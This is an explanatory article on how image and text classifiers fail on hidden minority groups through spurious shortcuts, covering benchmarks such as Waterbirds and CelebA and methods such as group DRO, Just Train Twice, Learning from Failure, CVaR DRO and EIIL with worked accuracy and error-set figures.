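# Finding hidden minority groups from training errors, feature clusters and slice discovery

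## The problem: failures that average accuracy hides

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might sort chest X-rays into those with and without a collapsed lung, or online comments into toxic and non-toxic. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. A classifier can have very high average accuracy and still do badly on a small, recognisable part of its inputs.

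The cause is often a shortcut, also called a spurious attribute, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. For example, water in the background is a decent clue that a bird is a gull, but some gulls are photographed in car parks. A model that relies on a shortcut fails mostly on examples where the shortcut is misleading, and these are rare, so average accuracy barely falls. If developers knew which examples these were, they could measure the failure and train against it. Usually nobody has recorded this, so recent methods try to identify the examples from the data and the model alone.

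### The Waterbirds example

The standard test case is an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, they put 95% of each kind of bird on its matching background, so a model that used only the background would classify 95% of them correctly.

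A group is the set of examples that have the same label and the same value of the shortcut. Waterbirds has four such groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on the 4,795 Waterbirds training images and measured its test accuracy on each group.

| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test accuracy | Points added to the average |
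|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% | 72.44 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% | 21.23 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% | 2.81 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0.85 |

The last column is each group's accuracy multiplied by its share, and it sums to 97.3%, the average accuracy that Liu and colleagues report. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 72.6%. Waterbirds on land contribute less than one point to the average, so if the model got all of them wrong, the average would still be 96.5%.

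Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few of the rare images to measure accuracy on them reliably. To report an average, they then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Without that weighting, accuracy on the balanced test set is about 86%, which would make a developer suspect a problem. But balancing a test set this way requires group annotations, which developers usually lack. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds whose validation set keeps the training skew (its training counts also differ from those above by a dozen images). Only 13 of the 1,199 validation images show waterbirds on land, so a single error changes that group's accuracy by almost eight points.

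Average accuracy also fails to rank models correctly. Sagawa and colleagues trained their own network on Waterbirds with default settings and also got 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on the worst group. Their network errs on 40% of its worst group and the other on 27%, although the two have the same average accuracy. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

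### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), produces this pattern for a simple reason. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$L_{\text{average}}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

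$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where the sum runs over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, and the maximum picks the group with the highest average loss. If the waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they now carry all the weight. In practice the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group, raises the weight of groups with high loss after each step, and scales the model's updates accordingly.

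Group DRO does not work well with default settings, because a large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves the objective almost nothing to reduce. With these settings, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and on a dataset of celebrity faces it did no better than ordinary training (41.1% for both). It needed strong regularisation, either a heavy penalty on large weights or stopping training after a few passes, to keep the network from memorising every example. With those settings tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training tuned in the same way, and average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

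Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so it can't be used when nobody has annotated the groups. It is still a good benchmark for methods that must work without those labels.

### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur alongside Waterbirds.

- **CelebA** contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, the label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender: there are 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men.
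- **MultiNLI** contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences, the label is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which occurs in 11,158 contradictions but only 1,521 entailments and 1,992 neutral pairs.
- **CivilComments** contains about 448,000 online comments, by the count in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023), the label is whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of one of eight demographic identities, which *WILDS* (2020) lists as male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

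Liu and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO on all four datasets. They took the group DRO figures for the first three from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 97.3% | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.9% |
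| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 82.4% | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% | 69.9% |

The group with the lowest accuracy is not always the smallest. On MultiNLI, the ordinary model does worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, while its accuracy on the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, is 80.4%. In CivilComments, one comment can mention several identities, so Liu and colleagues score 16 overlapping groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, point out that other researchers merge the identities into a single attribute and score four groups, so two papers' worst-group figures on CivilComments may not measure the same thing.

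The four datasets also differ in how well they test shortcut learning. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) asked how much of each task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They trained one model normally and another with more weight on small groups, then compared the likelihoods the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst test group, using the log of their ratio. A high value means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and CivilComments 1.00, but MultiNLI scored −0.15. MultiNLI also failed a further check, that benchmarks with similar scores should rank methods similarly. These findings are somewhat at odds with the eleven points that group DRO gained on MultiNLI in Sagawa and colleagues' own comparison, so they are a reason to give MultiNLI results less weight, but not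 to ignore them.

Waterbirds passed these checks, but it has flaws. LaBonte and colleagues note that some of its labels are known to be wrong. The pasted birds also look odd. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that every multimodal language model it examined, without any training on Waterbirds, did worse on the images with misleading backgrounds. But it warns that such models may also err because the images are synthetic.

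### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem its name. It studied a network that detects 14 chest conditions from X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in images without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The drain was a shortcut for the network, since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one.

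The radiologist then marked which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and the team recomputed the results using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. This gap is especially dangerous because patients with a drain are already in treatment, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

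Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which a class contains unlabelled subsets and the model does much worse on some of them. This can happen without shortcuts. Their hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and the difficulty of seeing subtle fractures is enough to explain the gap. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two causes. A subset may be inherently hard because its members resemble another class, in which case no training method can push the error below a certain floor. Or it may merely be rare, so that ordinary training gives it little weight, in which case group DRO can help if the subset's members are known. A method that searches for high error can find either kind, so some of the real failure groups it finds may not be fixable.

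Medical AI developers test on subsets, but only on those they have records for. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate evaluation by patient demographics, medical characteristics and scanning equipment. It describes this evaluation as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and notes that it requires metadata identifying the subsets. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that slicing by recorded attributes is still the standard approach in medical imaging and misses whatever the clinical logs leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also says that clinically relevant failures do not always match the available metadata.

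### What a discovery method starts from

A discovery method starts with inputs, their class labels and a trained model (or the means to train one). It therefore also has the model's predictions and mistakes, but not the group annotations. In the Waterbirds case, it has the images, the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", and a network that is right 97.3% of the time, but no record of the backgrounds or any hint that they matter.

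Some methods infer the minority group from the model's training errors, and others cluster the network's internal features. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* calls a third approach slice discovery. A slice is a set of examples that share a characteristic, and the aim is to find slices that have a high error rate and are meaningful to a person.

On a benchmark, researchers can withhold the group annotations from the method and use them afterwards to check its results. Outside benchmarks, they have no such annotations to check against. Stanford AI Lab points out that it is very hard to estimate how often a method misses a failing slice when nobody knows all the slices on which the model fails.

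Most evaluations of methods for finding hidden groups use three measures, and one count from Liu and colleagues illustrates all three. Their method starts by collecting the training examples that a deliberately limited first model gets wrong. On Waterbirds, this set has about 257 images, of which 49 are waterbirds on land.

- **Recall** is the share of the true group that the set contains: 49 of 56, or 87.5%.
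- **Precision** is the share of the set that belongs to the true group: 49 of about 257, or 19.1%.
- **Enrichment** is how many times more common the group is in the set than in the training data: 19.1% against 1.2%, or about 16 times.

None of these measures is very useful alone. A set containing all 4,795 training images has perfect recall, but its precision is 1.2% and its enrichment is exactly 1. Precision is perfect for a set containing a single waterbird on land, but recall is under 2%. The maximum enrichment also depends on how rare the group is, and a set reaches it by containing only members of that group. The maximum is about 86 for waterbirds on land and 2 for a group that makes up half the data. An enrichment of 16 for waterbirds on land is a real signal, but about four in five images in that set are something else.

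### Finding, naming and improving

A discovery method might achieve three things that are easily confused: finding the members of a group, naming the group, and improving the model's accuracy on it. Precision and recall measure how well the method finds the members. Naming the group means producing a description that a person can check and act on, such as "collapsed lungs without a chest drain". Worst-group accuracy measures the improvement.

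Naming a group and finding its members are separate tasks, and doing one does not complete the other. After the radiologist spotted the missing drains, someone still had to go through the collapsed lungs in the test set and mark each one. The set of 257 contains many of the waterbirds on land, but a person who pulls ten random images from it will see about two of them, and could easily fail to guess what the set has in common.

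Identifying the worst group more precisely does not always improve accuracy on it. Liu and colleagues trained a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong, and it reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When they replaced every image in this error set with a random image from the same group, accuracy was 86%, so the mix of groups mattered far more than the particular images. Removing all the waterbirds on water made the set more precise, since those images are not in the worst group, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7%.

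Rough groups can also be good enough for training. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA without the gender annotation, using "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, instead. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct annotation and 37.8% with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues note that on CivilComments, simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels gives worst-group accuracy comparable to that of group DRO. Balancing labels doesn't involve searching for groups, so matching its accuracy on CivilComments doesn't show that a discovery method found any.

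## Reading the minority group from training errors

The simplest way to look for a minority group is to train a model briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong. If the model learns the shortcut before it learns the feature that defines the label, its early mistakes should be on examples where the shortcut suggests the wrong label. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues used to produce the set of 257 Waterbirds images discussed above, is the clearest example of this approach.

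### Why a limited model fits the shortcut first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found that a shortcut greatly reduced accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the real feature. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which almost every image of a given digit has the same colour. They first trained a network to name the digit when colour was a reliable clue in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, it was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without the correlation. When the network instead had to name the colour and the digit was the misleading clue, its accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% for a network trained without the correlation.

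The training loss showed the same pattern. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on images with the usual colour quickly dropped to almost zero. The loss on the other images rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the majority. When the shortcut was the harder feature, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable, so early errors would not have distinguished the groups.

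*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones. It finds that this tendency can harm some groups even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because those groups are more complex for the model. Early errors therefore show which examples are hard for the model, but a misleading shortcut is only one possible reason they are hard.

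Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved a version of the argument for a two-layer network. They treat each input as the sum of a core feature $v_c$ (the bird), a shortcut feature $v_s$ (the background) and random noise. At the start of training the network behaves almost like a linear model, and after $t$ steps the two features push its output by amounts proportional to

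$$\text{core: } t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut: } t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of training examples with label $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those with shortcut value $s$, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number with shortcut value $s$ but the other label. The squared lengths measure how strong each feature is as a signal.

Putting the Waterbirds counts into these formulas gives a rough idea of which mistakes to expect. In a picture of a waterbird on land, the bird pushes the output towards "waterbird" with a weight of 1,113, the number of waterbirds, while the land pushes it towards "landbird" with a weight of 3,498 − 56 = 3,442. If bird and background are equally strong signals, the background outweighs the bird and the network is wrong. In a picture of a landbird on water, the bird has a weight of 3,682 and the water only 1,057 −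 184 = 873, so the network is right unless the background is more than four times as strong a signal as the bird. Real networks are much more complicated, but JTT's error set is lopsided in the same way.

Yang and colleagues also analysed the end of this near-linear phase. They measured each feature's noise by the ratio $R = \sigma/\|v\|$ of its spread to its size, written $R_s$ for the spurious feature and $R_c$ for the core feature. At that point, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for examples in a majority group. If the background is a much cleaner signal than the bird, the network relies almost entirely on the background. This already classifies most of the data correctly, so little loss remains to make the network learn the bird. A large network eventually memorises the rare examples too, so a method that uses training errors has to limit the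 model in some way.

### Just Train Twice

JTT limits the first model mainly by stopping it early:

1. Train a model with ordinary training for only $T$ epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ordinary training.

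The second model minimises

$$L_{\text{JTT}}(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues used $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$ on Waterbirds, $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ on CelebA, and $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 6$ on the two text datasets. They chose these values by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group annotations, so the method still uses some group labels.

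The table compares worst-group accuracy for JTT, ordinary training and group DRO. The last two columns are arithmetic from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap JTT closes | Change in average accuracy from ordinary training to JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% | −4.0 points |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% | −7.6 points |
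| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% | −3.8 points |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% | −1.5 points |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO without group annotations on the training data. The improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA seems solid, since Yang and colleagues later ran JTT and got 83.1% and 81.5%, averaged over three runs. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because simply balancing the labels does about as well there.

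### What the error set contains

To check whether the first model's errors identified the minority groups, Liu and colleagues compared the error set with the true group annotations, which JTT had not used in training. For each dataset, they took the group on which the ordinary model was least accurate and measured how much of it was in the error set. The last column below is again calculated here from the recall, the precision and the group's share of the data.

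| Dataset | Recall of the worst group | Precision | Error set as a share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |

The error sets have high recall but low precision. MultiNLI is the weakest case by far. Its error set contains 30% of the training data and 67% of the worst group, which is only about twice what a random sample of that size would contain. A person would have to read about 45 sentence pairs from that set to find one from the worst group.

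Liu and colleagues also published the enrichment of every group, which is enough to reconstruct the error set for Waterbirds. The set has about 257 images, 49 of them waterbirds on land. For each of the other groups, multiplying the size of the error set by the group's enrichment and its share of the training data gives the count. All the counts in the table are calculated from the published figures, so rounding in those figures could shift them by a few images.

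| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the error set | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 19% | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 1% | 0.1% |

About 72% of the error set are waterbirds, on either background, and more than half of the set are waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that label imbalance is the cause, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data and a half-trained model tends to predict "landbird" when it is unsure about a picture.

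The same tendency to predict "landbird" helps the first model classify landbirds on water, so it misclassifies only about 37% of them. For finding all images with misleading backgrounds, not just the worst group, the error set has a precision of about 46%, which is much better than chance because such images make up 5% of the training data. Its recall is only about 49%.

On CelebA, blond men have an enrichment of 10.44 and blond women 5.42. Blond women still make up about three quarters of the error set because they far outnumber blond men, although gender predicts their hair colour correctly. Women who are not blond, for whom gender is misleading, have an enrichment of 0.01 and are almost absent from the error set.

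The CivilComments error set is more extreme. The eight groups of toxic comments, one for each identity, all have enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58, and none of the eight non-toxic groups exceeds 0.09. So the error set is more or less a list of toxic comments, whichever identity they mention. It contains 96.9% of the worst group (toxic comments that mention Christians) because it contains nearly all toxic comments. This fits the success of plain label balancing on the same dataset, and means high recall here is poor evidence that JTT can detect a shortcut.

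### Why retraining on such a mixed set works

Repeating the error set helps a lot, even though most of its images aren't from the worst group. The second model's training set helps explain why. With $\lambda = 100$, the reconstructed counts give about 30,300 training images, including repeats. The table below shows how well the background predicts the label in this set, again calculated from the counts.

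| Training set | Share of images on water that show waterbirds | Share of images on land that show waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 2% |
| Error set repeated 100 times | 67% | 56% |
| The same, after removing waterbirds on water from the error set | 13% | 56% |

The background nearly determines the label in the original data but is only slightly informative after the repetition, so the second model has to rely on the bird.

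The third row suggests why worst-group accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set. If they kept $\lambda$ at 100, the removal reversed the shortcut, because most birds on water were now landbirds. The waterbirds on water help the retraining work, even though they count as false positives if one judges the error set as a list of minority examples.

Swapping each image for a random one from the same group leaves every figure in the table unchanged, which fits with how little the swap affected accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially in a further experiment, where Liu and colleagues replaced the images whose background matched the bird with random matching images, and the mismatched images with random mismatched ones. This second swap also changes the balance of labels. About 77% of all matching images are landbirds on land, so a random draw replaces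 most of the 136 waterbirds on water with landbirds on land. Liu and colleagues mention label balance as a possible cause of the drop. That explanation makes the two results consistent, with accuracy depending on how many images come from each of the four groups.

Giving extra weight to exactly the examples where the shortcut misleads, identified from the true annotations, produced worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. A perfect list of minority examples was less useful for training than JTT's noisy one because the same weight was applied to two groups of different sizes. On Waterbirds, a weight of about 19 would make the background uninformative, but only 23% of the weighted images would then be waterbirds, as in the original data. Separate weights for each group would avoid this.

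### Learning from Failure

JTT makes one hard decision about each example and keeps it. Learning from Failure, the earlier method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side and adjusts the weight of each example continuously. The first network is biased on purpose. Where ordinary training would use the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$, with $p$ the probability the network gives to the correct label, this network minimises

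$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla \ell_{\text{GCE}} = p^{\,q}\,\nabla(-\log p)$$

where $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The second formula shows the effect. The gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the network, is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an example that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence, while an example at probability 0.01 keeps only 10%. The network reinforces what it finds easy and mostly ignores the rest.

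The second network learns with the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

$$W_i = \frac{\ell_i^{\text{biased}}}{\ell_i^{\text{biased}} + \ell_i^{\text{second}}}$$

where the two losses are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. If the biased network has a loss of 3 on a waterbird on land and the second network has a loss of 1, the weight is 0.75. For a landbird on land with losses of 0.05 and 0.45, it is 0.1.

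The method needs the deliberate bias in its first network. On Colored MNIST, with 99% of the training images in their digit's usual colour, the full method reached 74.0% accuracy on test images where colour was uninformative. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the ordinary loss instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than ordinary training alone (50.3%). A network trained with the ordinary loss also learns something about the digits, so its losses no longer distinguish the images where colour misleads.

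On CelebA, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on faces where gender is a misleading cue from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. In a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds, 77.2% on CelebA, 70.2% on MultiNLI and 58.8% on CivilComments, where it barely beat ordinary training. JTT scored higher on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues think Learning from Failure is less stable to train because it updates two networks in turn.

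Learning from Failure is also less convenient for identifying the hidden group. Its example weights shift throughout training, so getting a set to inspect requires choosing a point in training and a weight threshold. Nam and colleagues suggest that examples that are hard for their biased network could help people discover unknown biases, but they measure accuracy, not the precision or recall of such a set.

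### CVaR DRO and the moving target

A third approach dispenses with the separate first model. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. For a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the objective is

$$L_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{with } \sum_{i} w_i = 1 \text{ and } 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

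Because the weights are capped, the maximum spreads them evenly over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss, so training minimises the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$. No group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than this worst fraction. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, made the approach practical for large datasets. They proved that, for convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations their algorithms need does not depend on the size of the training set.

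In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CVaR DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. It beat ordinary training on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 points on MultiNLI, and it was far behind JTT on CelebA.

CVaR DRO reselects its examples at every step, whereas JTT's error set is fixed. Suppose waterbirds on land have the highest losses. The model trains on them, their losses fall, and other images replace them in the worst fraction. The model then stops training on waterbirds on land and starts relying on the background again, so their losses rise. Liu and colleagues tracked this on Waterbirds, where the best setting was $\alpha = 0.2$. At some points in training, the selected fifth of the data contained only about 20% of the waterbirds on land, as a random fifth would. JTT's error set contains nearly 90% of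 them throughout.

On CelebA the best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men in the training data. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of the selected examples than of JTT's error set. But so few examples were selected that they included only 13% of the blond men, while JTT's error set included almost 95%.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the constant re-selection was responsible by changing JTT to recompute the error set from the second model every $K$ epochs, retuning the other settings for each $K$. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% for $K = 10$, 72.1% for $K = 20$, 86.8% for $K = 30$ and 88.6% for $K = 50$. They conclude that holding the error set fixed seems critical, but the figures support a slightly weaker claim, since recomputing it every 50 epochs did a little better than never recomputing it (86.7%). The harm seems to come from changing the set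 before the model has time to learn from it.

### Environment inference from a reference model

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) starts from the idea that a trustworthy feature should predict the label equally well in every environment. An environment is a part of the data collected under its own conditions. Training methods based on this idea normally need someone to supply the environments. The paper's method, EIIL, infers two environments by looking for the split of the data under which a reference model's predictions are least consistent. The reference model usually comes from ordinary training.

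The split is soft at first. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment and $1 - q_i$ of belonging to the second. The reference model stays frozen, and the algorithm adjusts the probabilities by gradient steps to maximise

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i\, g_i\right| + \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-q_i)\, g_i\right|, \qquad g_i = \left.\frac{d}{dw}\,\ell_i(w)\right|_{w=1}$$

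where $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$ after multiplying the model's raw outputs by $w$. Raising $w$ makes the model more confident. If the sum for an environment is far from zero, the model is much too confident there or not nearly confident enough. Once the search is over, the algorithm draws a hard split at random from the probabilities.

With two labels this objective has a simple solution. Let $m_i$ be the amount by which the model's raw output for the correct label exceeds its output for the wrong one, and $p_i$ the probability it gives to the correct label. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative works out as

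$$g_i = -\,m_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

This is negative for every example the reference model gets right and positive for every example it gets wrong. Mixing the two kinds in one environment makes their values cancel, so the objective is highest when the soft partition puts all the errors in one environment and all the correct predictions in the other. A limited number of gradient steps may not reach this partition exactly, but on CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues used a faster version that sorts examples into bins, the environments did coincide with the reference model's errors and correct predictions.

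The larger difference from JTT is in the retraining. Creager and colleagues used the two inferred environments as the groups for group DRO, which adjusts each group's weight during training and needs no fixed $\lambda$. On Waterbirds, most images from both minority groups ended up in the same environment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true annotations. On CivilComments it rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true annotations. When Yang and colleagues ran both methods on Waterbirds, EIIL reached 83.5% and JTT 83.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

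Creager and colleagues proved that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, the best split puts the examples where shortcut and label agree in one environment and those where they disagree in the other. The result depends on that condition, which they tested on a two-class version of the coloured digits. Colour matched the label in about 85% of the training images, and they flipped a share of the labels at random to control how well the digit's shape predicted them. With 25% flipped, colour was the better predictor and ordinary training relied on it. In the test set, colour usually pointed to the wrong label, and ordinary training scored 13.8% while EIIL scored 68.4%. The flipped labels limit a model that uses only shape to 75%.

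With fewer than 10% of the labels flipped, shape was the better predictor, so ordinary training worked well. EIIL failed because its reference model had also learned to use shape. The model's errors were therefore unrelated to colour, and training on the split built from them gave worse results than ordinary training. EIIL did well at every noise level when given a hand-made reference model that used only colour, but building one requires already knowing the shortcut.

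On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features, such as background colour, first. JTT relies on the same reasoning.

### What the errors miss

Yang and colleagues found that both JTT and EIIL group many minority examples with the majority, which agrees with the earlier count of landbirds on water. They were comparing these methods with their own, so they had an interest in the result, but they also tested cases that the standard benchmarks leave out.

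UrbanCars is a dataset of city and country cars with two shortcuts: the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. JTT's results depended on how long its first model was trained. When that model was trained for one epoch, the final model lost 8.1 points of accuracy when the background was misleading and 13.3 when the object was. With two epochs, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3. Reducing the loss from one shortcut increased the loss from the other, because JTT treats all of the first model's errors as one group.

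They also looked for a naturally occurring shortcut. In Restricted ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photo collection with nine broad classes, they found that a network associated green leaves with insects, and they checked this by labelling the backgrounds by hand. JTT found 82.6% of the minority examples and EIIL found 78.8%. Retraining with JTT raised accuracy on minority frog images from 80.8% to 92.3% but lowered it on minority insect images from 91.7% to 75.0%. Retraining with EIIL lowered accuracy on both.

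A better way of reading errors can fix some of this. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, do not limit the first model at all. They train it fully on 80% of the training data and examine its predictions on the other 20%, which it has had no chance to memorise. Each of these held-out examples gets a weight proportional to

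$$\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label, $\gamma$ sets how strongly poor predictions count, and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for rare labels. They then retrain only the network's last layer with these weights. This adds about 6% to the cost of ordinary training, while JTT takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, where a suitable $\gamma$ gave the four groups fairly even shares of the total weight (23%, 15%, 31% and 31%).

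On CelebA the method reached 82.0%, hardly better than JTT, and no value of $\gamma$ balanced the groups. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the best possible weighting from the first model's predictions and the true labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With weights from the true groups, the same retraining reached 86%. Predictions and labels are not enough to separate the groups, because if the first model gives a blond man and a blond woman the same probability of being blond, any rule that uses only predictions and labels must give both the same weight. Telling them apart takes other information about the image, such as the first model's internal features.

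## What the error signal depends on: timing, tuning and clean labels

A first model's errors point to the minority group only while the model relies on the shortcut and has not yet memorised the exceptions. JTT stops training the first model after $T$ epochs to try to catch this period. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high for values between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

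If training stops too early, the errors reflect whatever the model has learned so far, which may not be the shortcut. A model that has learned only that landbirds are more common would label every bird a landbird, so its error set would be all 1,113 waterbirds. That set contains no landbirds on water, and only 5% of it is waterbirds on land, compared with 19% of JTT's actual error set.

If training goes on too long, the model fits the rare images one by one and the error set shrinks towards zero. Qiu and colleagues describe two extremes, in which the error set approaches either the whole training set or the empty set. Both turn JTT back into ordinary training, because repeating every example 100 times, or repeating none, leaves the proportions unchanged.

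*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) shows how much earlier error-based discovery depended on when training stopped. On Waterbirds, it reached 79% worst-group accuracy with the best stopping epoch and 68% without early stopping. Ordinary training reached 61% and group DRO 87%. Without early stopping, error-based discovery therefore lost 11 points of its 18-point gain over ordinary training.

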